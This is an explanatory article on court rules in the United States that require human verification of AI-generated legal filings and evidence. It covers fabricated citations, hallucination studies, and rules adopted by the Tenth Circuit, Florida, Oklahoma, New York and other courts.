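# Mandatory Human Review of AI-Generated and AI-Modified Material in Legal Work and Evidence

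## What is AI-generated or AI-modified material, and what does human review of it mean?

In legal work, human review of AI-generated material means that a responsible person checks an AI system's output against its sources before anyone relies on it. Since 2023, courts, bar associations and legislatures, especially in the United States, have been writing rules that require this check before a brief goes to a judge, a recording goes to a jury or a report goes into an official file. Most of the rules concern generative AI, which is software that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022.

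AI-generated material is what an AI system creates itself, such as the paragraphs and citations that software returns when a lawyer types in a question. AI-modified material is what a person made or recorded and an AI system then changed, such as a paragraph that a chatbot rewrote or a security video that software sharpened. A reviewer can compare modified material with the original. Generated material has no original, so the reviewer has to check it against whatever it is supposed to describe, which may be a court decision, a witness or an event.

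What counts as a source depends on how the material is used in a case. Briefs and motions present arguments, and their statements of law rest on published decisions and statutes that the signing lawyer, the opponent and the judge's clerk can all look up. Witness statements, recordings and software analyses (such as an estimate of a car's speed from video) are used to prove what happened, which can't be checked in published sources. If an AI tool changes "I think he was holding something" to "he was holding an object", only the witness can tell that the doubt was real. If a video has been enhanced, the proponent (the party that offers the evidence and must show that it is admissible) has to establish whether a detail came from the camera or from the software.

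Police reports and court orders are official records that people act on without the author present. A prosecutor may decide on a charge from the police report alone, and a court order binds the parties. An opponent has a motive to find mistakes in a brief, but it may be much later before anyone with a similar motive reads a police report.

### How AI text goes wrong

A language model, the software behind a chatbot, writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Legal citations follow a fixed pattern of party names, volume, page, court and year, so a model can easily produce a well-formed citation to a case that no court decided. People usually call this a hallucination, but "fabricated citation" is more exact and covers any reference to a case, statute or quotation that does not exist.

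The standard example is *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, an opinion that ChatGPT made up in 2023. It had a docket number, a panel of three real judges and a page reference in the Federal Reporter, the series that prints federal appeals decisions. Judge P. Kevin Castel found in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) that the docket number belonged to an unrelated case and the page reference led to a different court's decision.

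A false quotation is harder to spot. In *How AI introduces errors into your documents*, Ehrlich (2026), an appellate specialist, describes nearly filing a brief that contained one. The brief cited and discussed a real case correctly, but on the next page it included a pithy quotation that the court had never written. The quotation summarized the holding fairly, and Ehrlich had already marked the case as checked.

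Other filings cite a real case but describe it wrongly. The invented *Varghese* opinion did this too, citing *In re Rimstat*, a real decision about penalties for lawyers' misconduct, in a discussion of how bankruptcy halts other lawsuits. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, counts 933 such misdescriptions among the 2,203 court matters in the researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of AI errors.

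Demir's own experiment suggests one reason. It gave models passages from court opinions with the description of a cited case's holding blanked out, and asked them to choose the right holding from a list. In 1,670 of the 5,314 items, Demir had replaced the right answer with "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those items, depending on the model. Most of the six were vendors' cheaper versions, running with little or no reasoning, so a lawyer with a top model may fare better. But the tendency to offer the nearest available authority can lead a model to fill a brief with real cases that don't support the points they are cited for.

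All of these are errors of commission, mistakes in the text that a reader can find by checking it against its source. An error of omission leaves out something that should be there. For example, a brief might cite five genuine cases accurately but omit the one appellate decision that binds the judge. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, reports that a New York judge calls a version of this "jurisdictional slippage" and considers it a major fault of AI-drafted filings. Ehrlich traces omissions to how lawyers phrase their questions. A lawyer who asks a tool for a case that supports a proposition, and checks only that the case supports it, will not see contrary authority.

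A specialist who knows the leading cases will often notice from memory that the output has left something out. Williams's argument that reviewing the output cannot reveal an omission even in principle, because the only way to find what is missing is to do the research again, is therefore a little too strong. But a self-represented litigant (a party who appears without a lawyer) or a lawyer new to the field has no such memory to draw on.

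Specialized products reduce some of these errors. The large legal publishers' tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the user's question. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put more than 200 legal questions to the 2024 versions of three such products and graded the answers by hand. Each product hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI answered 65% accurately, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately. One Lexis+ AI answer applied a constitutional test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, and a Westlaw answer relied on a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

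Magesh and colleagues counted as a hallucination any answer that contained incorrect information or wrongly said that a source supported it, so those percentages are not rates of invented cases, though they are often misread that way. The publishers have also revised the products since they were tested. Newer models have not obviously solved the problem. Demir cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which citation errors did not consistently decline. In October 2026, a federal court was dealing with filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

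### *Mata v. Avianca*

The case that prompted the present rules was an injury claim. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit because Mata had brought it too late. On March 1, 2023, Mata's lawyers filed an opposition that relied on court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

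Steven Schwartz did the research and writing, but he was not admitted to practice in that court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed the document. LoDuca testified that he had read it for "flow" and large grammatical errors. He had not opened any of the cases it cited. A person did read the text before it went to the judge, but only to proofread it, and proofreading cannot catch fabricated cases because they read like real ones.

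Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find most of the cases. Mata's lawyers did not withdraw the document. In April Judge Castel ordered them to produce copies of the decisions, and they filed excerpts. By then Schwartz had searched for the full text of *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he supposed it might be unpublished or hard to get. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. Mata's lawyers began to admit the truth only on May 25, after Castel had ordered one of them to show why the court should not impose a sanction (a penalty).

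On June 22 Castel imposed a $5,000 fine, as Lee (2023) reported in *$5000 Fine for Lawyers Using ChatGPT to Sue Avianca*. Lee says six of the cases were fictitious, while Rodriguez (2026), in *Harboring No Hallucinations*, says nine, which is also the number of decisions Castel had ordered the lawyers to produce.

The penalty in *Mata* rested on what the lawyers did after they had reason to doubt the cases, though people also rightly cite the decision as a warning against trusting a chatbot. Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted what they had done by March or April. He opens the opinion by stating that there is "nothing inherently improper" about using a reliable AI tool for assistance.

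### The duties that already existed

Castel reached that result without a rule about AI. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in the federal trial courts, requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every pleading and motion. By presenting the paper, the signer certifies that it has no improper purpose, that its legal contentions are supported by existing law or a serious argument for changing the law, and that its factual contentions have evidence behind them or probably will after further investigation. The signer must certify this after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", which lawyers shorten to "reasonable inquiry".

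The rule covers invented citations even though it does not mention software. An invented case is not existing law, and a lawyer who has not opened any of the cited decisions will struggle to show that the inquiry was reasonable. The wording does not settle how much checking is enough when the tool is good and the error is subtle. Rodriguez finds that federal judges have answered inconsistently. Many treat reliance on a fictitious authority as a violation even when it was unintentional, while some have declined to penalize lawyers who did not know the authority was fictitious.

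Rule 11 does not cover discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence before trial. A party seeking sanctions must first serve the motion on the other side and give it 21 days to withdraw the challenged filing (the "safe harbor"). A judge can also act without a motion, after ordering the signer to explain. Any penalty must be limited to what is enough to deter repetition, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign.

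In Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, the American Bar Association (ABA) applied its model rules of professional ethics to generative AI. The ABA is a voluntary national body, and its model rules bind lawyers only in states that have adopted a version of them. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", though they may draw on other people's expertise to get it. They must also verify the tool's output, and how much they must check depends on the tool and "the specific task that it performs". They may check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the tool's results.

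Such a sliding scale makes sense for a profession that uses the same software to tidy an email and to research an appeal. Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, objects that lawyers lack the information to apply it. To decide how much checking a task needs, a lawyer must know how often the tool fails at that task, how badly, and how likely a reviewer is to notice. Existing studies measure how often particular products made errors at one moment, but not how severe the errors were or how easily a person detects them. The objection is fair for the lower end of the scale, where a lawyer can rarely prove that light checking was enough. It is weaker for citations in a court filing, because checking them is a defined task that a lawyer can do in full.

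Most errors of omission go undetected by both layers. ABA Model Rule 3.3 requires lawyers to disclose controlling authority that is directly against them, but only if they know of it. A lawyer who does not know of a case because an AI tool failed to retrieve it has not broken that rule, although a client might well complain of incompetence.

### How much AI text now reaches the courts

Growth in AI use is much of the reason courts kept writing new rules, even if the old duties covered *Mata*. The State Bar of Texas reported in *Texas attorneys' AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) that 62% of Texas lawyers used AI, up from 30% two years before. Among those users, 63% used ChatGPT, about twice as many as used the leading legal product, and the most common purpose was legal research. The fabricated case *Varghese* also came from using a general chatbot for legal research.

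Other surveys found higher use. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) bases its headline figure on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 70% of law-firm attorneys use AI at least weekly, and that the share using it three or more times a week rose from 27% to 47% in a year. Some variation is expected because the surveys reached different lawyers and measured different things. LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) describes a survey of 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am. Nearly seven in ten used generative AI for work in the autumn of 2025, but most law firms had no formal AI policy or training program, which matters for review.

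Measuring AI text in the filings themselves is harder. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, to check 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. They drew 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms were rare. The flagged share then rose to 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in the first months of 2026.

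The last figure represents 36 complaints out of 200, and sampling error alone gives a range of about 13% to 24%. The sample includes complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, but it underrepresents the self-represented because it came from a public archive that depends on uploads by users who are disproportionately lawyers, journalists and researchers. Shah and Levy therefore consider their estimate a lower bound. *The New Pro Se* (2026) covers only self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights and certain statutory cases. It used a different detection method, which flagged AI use in 13.9% of complaints not written on a standard form. That is an average over the whole period since generative AI arrived, so it does not contradict the higher figure for 2026.

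AI drafting may be further along in state courts, which hear nearly all American cases. Researchers at Stanford found signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, and in almost none from 2022. A single detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026). The researchers calibrated their own estimate on filings in which judges had found fabricated citations. AI drafting has clearly increased, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain. A detector's flag is evidence of how someone drafted a text, but not of whether anyone checked it.

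### Ban, disclosure, verification, certification, record-keeping

Rule-makers have five main instruments, and public discussion tends to conflate them. An example shows how much they differ. Suppose a lawyer drafts a paragraph arguing that the defendant's bankruptcy paused the deadline for suing, then asks a chatbot to improve the wording. The new version reads better, but the chatbot has added a citation to a real case about something else.

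A ban would keep an AI-generated paragraph out of a brief even if its citation were correct. New York's court system comes close to a ban for its own judges and employees. Its interim policy describes general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal writing and research. A ban covering all lawyers would be hard to define because the research platforms they use every day now include generative AI.

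Disclosure means stating that AI was used. A lawyer can comply by adding a line to the brief, even if the brief still contains a bad citation, though the disclosure gives the judge and the opponent a hint about where to look for errors. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI, according to Magesh and colleagues.

A verification duty requires the lawyer to open each cited case, read enough of it to see whether it is relevant, and remove it if it isn't. It doesn't require anyone to tell the court that a chatbot was involved. New York's model rule for filings, which individual judges may adopt, for example, requires users to "carefully review" the document and "independently ensure" that it contains no fabricated cases, statutes or other material. The State Bar of California has proposed a similar duty to verify that cited authorities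 exist and are accurate. The weakness of such duties is that a breach normally comes to light only when somebody else finds the error.

Certification requires the lawyer to do the same reading and then sign a statement that it took place. If the lawyer signs without reading, the statement is false even if every citation is sound, and a judge can hold the lawyer personally responsible for it. Under New York's model rule, the signature certifies that the review happened, whereas a Texas proposal would have signers represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. A careful lawyer who missed one false quotation would therefore have made a false statement only under the Texas wording.

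Record-keeping means that the firm stores an audit trail of who used the tool, on what sources, and what it first produced. This doesn't change the text, so a stray citation still reaches the judge unless someone happens to check it. The audit trail is useful later, when a court wants to know how the citation got there and whether anyone checked it. Judge Castel had to work this out three months after the filing, from the affidavits and courtroom testimony of two lawyers who had each left the checking to someone or something else.

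## What do court rules require of lawyers who file AI-assisted documents?

A court rule on AI-assisted filings has to specify what triggers the duty to check, who must do the checking, what that person must check, how the lawyer attests to it, and what the penalty is for a breach. American courts differ so much on these points that a brief that complies with one court's rule can break another's. The most recent major rule comes from the Tenth Circuit in Denver, the first federal appeals court to adopt one.

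### The Tenth Circuit's rule

The Tenth Circuit hears appeals from Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. It opened its draft to public comment on September 18, 2026 and posted the final version on November 20. According to the court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page (FRAP is the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure), changes to its own rules take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawyers filing there in December 2026 therefore still work under the older, general duties.

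The September draft applied to lawyers and self-represented litigants who had used AI to prepare a document. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relays Reuters, they would have had to certify that a person had independently checked that every cited authority existed, that the quotations were correct, that the references and legal analysis were reliable, and that the document met procedural and ethical requirements. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that they had not checked.

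The final rule appears to be narrower, as neither of two reports on it mentions legal analysis. *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ, lists checks that the authorities exist, that quotations and references are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the document's arguments. According to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, the certificate covers cited authorities and quotations. Both reports are short summaries, so the phrase "legal analysis" could still be in the rule itself. Lawyers who practice in the circuit can check the marked-up version that the court posted alongside the rule.

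The wording of a rule affects which errors a reviewer must catch. Suppose a brief cites a real decision for a four-part test, quotes it correctly, and then argues only three of the parts. A reviewer who checks only whether each citation supports the brief could approve the paragraph, because the decision supports what the brief takes from it. If the reviewer also had to vouch for the legal analysis, they would have to notice the missing part.

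Other provisions of the new rule resemble Rule 11, which governs only the federal trial courts. According to РАПСИ, a filing must not have an improper purpose such as delay or increasing costs, and the record must support its statements of fact. The court can act on its own initiative or on a party's motion, against the lawyer who signed, the client, or both. It can refuse to consider an argument, strike the document, dismiss the appeal or leave the lower court's decision in place. It can also impose a fine, make the offender pay the opponent's costs, and begin disciplinary proceedings that could end in a reprimand, suspension or loss of the right to appear before it.

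The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, proposed a similar rule in 2023 but abandoned it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule* reproduced the draft, which would have added a sentence to the certificate of compliance for appellate filings. Lawyers and unrepresented filers would have certified either that they had used no generative AI in drafting or that a human had reviewed and approved "all generated text, including all citations and legal analysis". Filers who had not used generative AI would still have had to certify that, whereas the Tenth Circuit's September draft placed the duty only on people who had used AI.

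The Fifth Circuit declined to adopt the rule on June 12, 2024, after lawyers objected that existing duties were enough. In its notice, the court also warned that "'I used AI' will not be an excuse for an otherwise sanctionable offense" (quoted in Paykin, 2026, *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*).

### Rules in other courts

In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended Rule 2.515 so that anyone who signs a filing in any Florida court represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", the legal journalist Ambrogi (2026) reported. The requirement took effect on June 15 and applies whether or not AI was used. The court acted on its own motion, mainly to replace the lower courts' assorted AI orders with one statewide rule. It took public comments afterwards, until August 11.

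*Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* of the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest court for criminal cases, covers any part of a document "produced or modified by generative AI, whether in whole or in part". Trial courts in the state have begun to adopt AI rules too. Focal News' *Oklahoma and Canadian County Courts Impose New AI Verification Rules* reported in late November 2026 that courts in two counties, including the one that contains Oklahoma City, now require anyone who files an AI-drafted document to verify its accuracy.

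Connecticut's state judges issued a requirement in June 2026 to verify AI output in filings. It covers evidence as well as legal authorities, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

In New York, Part 161 of the court system's rules took effect on June 1, 2026, and turned what had been an optional model for individual judges into a statewide duty. Judges may still adopt the model wording for their own courtrooms, write something different or add nothing. A bill, A.8546, would depart from this approach by requiring a separate affidavit (a sworn statement) with every AI-assisted paper. The bill was pending in July 2026, when Paykin published a critical analysis of it for the state bar association. If it does not pass by the end of 2026, when the two-year legislative session ends, it will have to start again.

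Individual federal trial judges also issue standing orders, which bind only the lawyers in cases before them. One of the most demanding is Colorado judge Nina Wang's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which has required a certificate with every filing since December 1, 2025, even if nobody used AI. A lawyer who appeals a ruling of Wang's after New Year will have to follow the Tenth Circuit's rule instead.

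| Rule and status | Trigger | Who must check | What to check | How the lawyer attests | Penalty in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit rule, effective January 1, 2027 | Use of AI in preparing the document | A human | Authorities exist, quotations and references are accurate, decisions support the arguments | Certification | Loss of the argument, striking, dismissal or affirmance, fines, opponent's costs, discipline |
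| Fifth Circuit proposal, abandoned June 2024 | Any filing with a certificate of compliance | A human | All generated text, including citations and legal analysis | Certificate of non-use or of review | Never in force |
| Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals Rule 1.17, adopted | Generative AI used in drafting | "A person responsible for the document" | Accuracy of every portion that AI produced or modified | No separate statement | Loss of the argument, striking, contempt |
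| Florida Rule 2.515(d)(2), in force since June 15, 2026 | Every signed filing | Nobody named; the signer answers for the result | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | Signature | Reprimand, contempt, striking, dismissal, costs, fees |
| Connecticut requirement, issued June 2026 | Generative AI output in a filing | The lawyer or self-represented filer | Citations, legal authorities and evidence | No certificate reported | Sanctions that can end the case |
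| New York Part 161, in force since June 1, 2026 | Use of AI tools in preparing a paper | The attorney | No fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Existing signature rule, with no disclosure | Existing sanctions for frivolous conduct |
| New York bill A.8546, pending in July 2026 | Drafting with generative AI, very broadly defined | "A human being" | The source material and the accuracy of the generated content | Separate affidavit | None of its own; perjury law covers knowing falsehoods |
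| Judge Wang's order, in force since December 1, 2025 | Every filing, with or without AI | "The filer or another human" | Language drafted by AI, and whether all citations are real | Certificate signed by everyone who drafted | Striking, with leave to file again |

### When the duty applies

Under Florida's rule, a lawyer who copies a wrong citation from an old brief makes the same false representation as one who takes it from a chatbot. The rule therefore doesn't need to define AI, and judges don't have to decide whether a particular program counts as generative. But it also contains no specific instruction for lawyers who have used AI, such as to recheck the passages the tool changed.

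Rules that apply only to AI must define which tools they cover, and the definition can be hard to apply to software that lawyers use every day. Oklahoma's definition covers any AI that produces material when a user enters "a prompt or query". That clearly includes chatbots. It probably excludes autocomplete suggestions on a phone or word processor, because the user has not asked for anything. It is less clear whether the definition covers a research platform, where the user enters a query and may get back a list of decisions, an AI-written summary of them, or both.

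The Santa Clara County Superior Court in California has drafted a more exact definition. Its *Rule 10 Artificial Intelligence* separates the new content that generative AI produces from material that software has "explicitly retrieved". The definition therefore covers the summary but not the list of decisions.

The New York bill, by contrast, defines generative AI too broadly. Its definition includes machine learning, "software, automation, and algorithms", and techniques meant to approximate a cognitive task. Paykin argues that this describes artificial intelligence in general and would cover Microsoft Word's grammar suggestions, Google Translate, services that warn lawyers when a court has overruled a case, software that makes a scanned exhibit searchable, and the calendar on a lawyer's phone.

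Some of those examples fall outside the bill, which would require an affidavit only for a paper "drafted with the assistance of" such a system. A calendar doesn't help draft anything, and making a scanned exhibit searchable isn't drafting. But the grammar suggestions do fall within the bill's wording, and if almost every brief needs an affidavit, judges can no longer use the affidavit to identify which briefs deserve a closer look.

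Other bodies have tried to exempt routine tools. The New York City Bar Association wrote in a 2024 ethics opinion that it did not intend for lawyers to disclose their use of auto-complete, grammar checks or search engines. The Federal Court of Canada requires a declaration only when AI created or generated content in a filing. It excludes software that only suggests edits, makes recommendations or comments on what a person has already written. Oklahoma's rule, by contrast, includes the word "modified", so it covers edits to a human's text.

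Even when every filing needs a certificate, lawyers still have to know what counts as using generative AI. Wang's order requires each certificate to state whether generative AI was used. It names ChatGPT, Harvey.AI and Google Gemini as examples but gives no further definition.

Judge Brantley Starr, a federal trial judge in Texas, introduced this either-or form in May 2023. It is unclear how many judges copied it. Paykin cites a Law360 report that about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had some kind of AI order by February 2024. That would be well over a hundred judges, while Magesh and colleagues mentioned only 25 or so for that spring. The two figures must be counts of different things.

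Paykin adds that most of those judges have since withdrawn or narrowed their orders or let them lapse. In July 2026, Paykin concluded that courts generally found existing rules sufficient. That was a fair reading of the Fifth Circuit's decision, but it was soon out of date. The federal trial court for the Middle District of Florida had already adopted an either-or certificate for all its filings in May, and the Tenth Circuit and the two Oklahoma counties followed in November.

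### What has to be checked

All of these texts address, in some form, whether a cited case exists, which is the easiest thing to check. That check is becoming the least useful one to do on its own. In an opinion recounting the history of its abandoned rule, the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law attributed to real cases.

The Tenth Circuit's rule addresses this most directly, because it separates whether a cited decision exists, whether it is quoted accurately, and whether it supports the argument. To certify that a decision supports the argument, somebody has to read the relevant part of it, not just look up the case name in a database.

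Florida's wording is harder to apply. A case is not "accurately cited" if the volume or page is wrong, and probably not if the quotation is made up. But lawyers often use "cite" to mean only the reference, and on that reading a brief could accurately cite a case that has nothing to do with the point. The Florida court could have covered misdescribed holdings by adding a few words. For now, a judge who finds a misdescribed holding can rely on a lawyer's general duty not to misstate the law.

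New York's Part 161 has a similar gap. It is aimed at "fabricated or fictitious" material, which includes an invented quotation but not a real holding that the brief overstates.

Oklahoma's rule is broader than any of these in one respect, because it requires the responsible person to verify the AI portion "as accurate" and does not limit this to law. Briefs in criminal appeals describe what happened at trial, and a lawyer may well ask an AI tool to summarize a long transcript for that purpose. If the summary states that a witness identified the defendant when the witness only said that the defendant looked familiar, the brief can be wrong even if every citation is correct. Oklahoma's rule covers this error, and so would the New York bill, which requires somebody to have "reviewed the source material". Florida's new representation does not, because it concerns only legal authorities.

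Connecticut's requirement expressly covers evidence, so lawyers there must verify AI-generated exhibits, such as accident reconstructions, as well as cases found by AI.

None of the adopted rules expressly requires a reviewer to look for authority that the AI tool left out. They all address only whether the document's contents are correct, which leaves omissions to the general duties of competence and candor. The Fifth Circuit's proposal and the Tenth Circuit's draft came closest because they referred to legal analysis, and an analysis that overlooks the controlling case is unreliable.

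### Who may do the checking

Most of the rules require review by a human, who need not be a lawyer. Wang's order requires "the filer or another human" to review AI-drafted language. The Fifth Circuit's proposal and the New York bill also specified only a human reviewer. As worded, these provisions would let a lawyer give the whole task to a paralegal, a trained assistant who is not licensed to practice law.

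A California appeals court rejected that arrangement in *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, decided on July 10, 2026. The magazine Reason published the main passages of the opinion. A lawyer named Floyd had used generative AI to add quotations to an opening brief during breaks in another client's trial. Some of the quotations were fictitious, and those concerned important points. Floyd said he had asked his paralegal to verify them. She said she had verified all of an earlier draft and understood that he had already checked what he added later.

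Floyd described this as a communication error in an otherwise sound system. He told the court that his office followed the California State Bar's guidance and required human verification of all AI output against primary sources. Justice Jeremy Goldman wrote that the plan would have been inappropriate even without the misunderstanding. Floyd had never intended to read the cases he added, or to have another lawyer read them. Under the guidance, "a lawyer must review all outputs", including analysis and citations, before submission to a court. Goldman also relied on *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 California decision under which attorneys have a fundamental duty to read the authorities they cite.

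The court also had a practical reason. The AI tool had supplied quotations that stated exactly the proposition Floyd wanted, including one supposedly from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier. Floyd had researched the same issue in the trial court and found nothing similar. The court said this should have been a red flag. A paralegal who had not done the earlier research could easily miss it.

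The court objected to a plan in which no lawyer would read the cases. Under the ruling, a paralegal can still confirm that a case exists and check a quotation against the original, and may do both more carefully than a lawyer in the middle of a trial. Deciding whether the case supports the argument, however, takes legal judgment.

It is less clear which lawyer must do the reading. The court criticized Floyd for not planning to have "any other lawyer" review the additions, which suggests a colleague could have done it. But it also found that he had failed to "review personally the principal legal authority on which his argument relied". The safest interpretation is that a lawyer may have a colleague check the minor citations, but the lawyer making the argument must personally read the main cases behind it. Floyd's $1,500 penalty rested on California guidance and case law, so courts elsewhere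 are free to disagree.

Oklahoma's phrase, "a person responsible for the document", falls between the two positions. In a rule about sanctions, it more naturally means someone who answers to the court for the document's contents, normally the lawyer who signs it or a party without a lawyer, though an office might also call a paralegal responsible for getting a brief out on time. New York's Part 161 places the duty directly on the attorney, who could presumably have an assistant help.

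The Tenth Circuit requires verification by a person, so a lawyer who relies only on an automated citation checker has not complied, even if it finds no problems. Florida's rule instead requires a representation that every authority exists and is cited accurately. If that is true, it doesn't matter whether a partner, a paralegal or a program did the checking. A careful human check doesn't make the representation true if one authority is false, though it might well persuade a judge to be lenient.

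### Certificates and penalties

Attestation can take forms ranging from an ordinary signature to a sworn statement. Florida and New York attach the duty to the signature that a filing already needs. Wang's certificate is separate and exempt from the page limit, and everyone who helped to draft the filing must sign it. This makes it harder for any of them to assume, as the lawyers in *Mata* did, that somebody else had checked the filing.

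Wang's sample wording goes beyond the order in two ways. It has the lawyer name the tool and certify that the client was told of its use and agreed to it, neither of which the body of the order requires. It also states that counsel of record, the lawyers formally appearing in the case, reviewed the cited authority, although the order would accept review by another human. Wang offers the samples only as illustrations, but a lawyer who copies one without thinking could certify more than the order requires, and perhaps something untrue.

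The penalties cover different failures. Wang can strike a filing that lacks a certificate without considering its substance, even if every citation is correct, but the lawyer may then refile it. Rule 11 and a statute on lawyers who needlessly prolong cases still apply to actual errors. Florida's sanctions apply to filings inconsistent with the signer's representation, but only after the signer has had notice and a chance to be heard. Under the New York bill, a lawyer who knowingly swore a false affidavit would risk a perjury charge, but Paykin points out that the bill sets no penalty for leaving the affidavit out. The least honest filers could therefore easily avoid the requirement.

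Some of the listed penalties fall mainly on the client. The Tenth Circuit and the Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals can both treat an argument as waived, meaning they will not consider it. In the Oklahoma court, the client is often appealing a criminal conviction and may lose a good argument because the lawyer did not check the brief, even though the client had no part in checking it.

### A worked example

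Suppose a lawyer has written a paragraph arguing that the judge should exclude a witness whom the other side named too late. She explains that courts generally exclude such witnesses but allow the testimony if the delay did no harm. She cites two real decisions and quotes one. The paragraph is too long, so she asks a chatbot to cut it by half.

The new version reads well and keeps both citations. But the chatbot has dropped the word "generally" and the exception for harmless delay, so the paragraph now describes an absolute rule. It has also removed the middle of the quotation without marking the cut. It has not invented any cases, and the lawyer might reasonably think of all this as editing.

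Because the tool modified the paragraph, Oklahoma's criminal appeals court requires a responsible person to verify that the modified portion is accurate. That person should catch the altered quotation and the missing exception. The court does not require anyone to disclose the use of the chatbot.

The Tenth Circuit's rule, at least as RAPSI describes it, would also catch both errors. Checking the quotations would expose the hidden cut, and checking whether the decisions support the stated rule would expose the overstatement, because they support only the qualified rule. The lawyer would have to certify that a human had done both checks.

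Judge Wang requires a certificate whether or not a lawyer used AI, but a lawyer who used a chatbot only to shorten her filing may find it hard to choose which one to file. The careful course is to disclose the use, because the order requires a certificate about the use of AI "in preparing the filing", which is broader than drafting. She could argue that the sample for non-users fits, since it states that generative AI "was not used to draft this filing" and shortening is not drafting. If she discloses, she or another person must review the sentences the chatbot wrote. The Fifth Circuit's proposal would have required her to make the same choice, and the Middle District of Florida's standing order does so now.

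In a Florida state court, by signing she represents that both authorities exist and that she has cited them accurately, whether or not she used the chatbot. The doctored quotation probably makes that representation untrue. The lost exception may not, because both references are correct and the error is in the sentence that cites them.

Part 161 would require her to review the whole paper carefully and make sure that it contains nothing fabricated, but it would not require disclosure. That duty probably covers the quotation, which now reads as a continuous passage the court never wrote, but not the lost exception. If A.8546 became law, she would also have to attach an affidavit stating that a human had gone back to the source material. The bill's wording might require the same affidavit if she had only accepted a shorter phrase from Word's grammar checker.

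According to Law360's summary, Connecticut's duty covers citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced. She supplied both citations herself, so the duty may not apply to them. The Canadian court exempts tools that only suggest changes, so she might not have needed a declaration if she had picked individual cuts from a list. Pasting in a complete rewrite looks more like having the tool create the text.

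The lawyer could meet the substance of all these rules with one routine. She can compare the two versions line by line to see what the chatbot changed, then check the changed sentences against the two decisions. Comparing the versions alone would show her that the chatbot had removed "generally", but it would not reveal a mistake that was already in her own draft.

### The request for a national rule

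Patty Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville, has emailed the judiciary's rulemaking body to propose amending Rule 11 so that everyone who signs a filing in any federal trial court would confirm that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026) described the request on June 1, days after Florida's Supreme Court had adopted nearly the same words. Barksdale argued that a national rule would fill a gap in Rule 11 and make separate standing orders unnecessary, including the one her own court had issued the month before.

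The proposal would extend Florida's approach nationwide, but it would not bind state courts or the federal appeals courts. It would share that approach's advantage of not having to define AI, and would leave the same doubt about what "accurately cited" means.

The request went to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, which planned to consider it in October, on the 21st according to PolicyRisk's *Court Rules Overhaul* (2026). A favorable vote could only have begun the process, because proposed amendments must go out for public comment before adoption. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026) lists Civil Rules 5, 5.2, 6 and 55 in the current round, but not Rule 11. New proposals normally go out each August and take more than two years to become law, so an amendment published in August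 2027 would ordinarily take effect in December 2029.

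## When must a human vouch for AI evidence at trial?

A judge who doubts a citation in a brief can look up the case, but has no comparable source to check when a prosecutor tells a jury that a program matched the defendant's face to a security video. Lawyers normally test a factual claim by cross-examining the person who makes it, asking what they saw, how sure they are and whether they have been wrong before, but they cannot cross-examine a program.

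Connecticut requires lawyers to verify AI-produced evidence themselves, but most American courts rely on their general rules of evidence. Federal rule-makers have spent three years considering whether those rules need a special provision for AI, and much of the debate is about when a human expert must vouch for the program.

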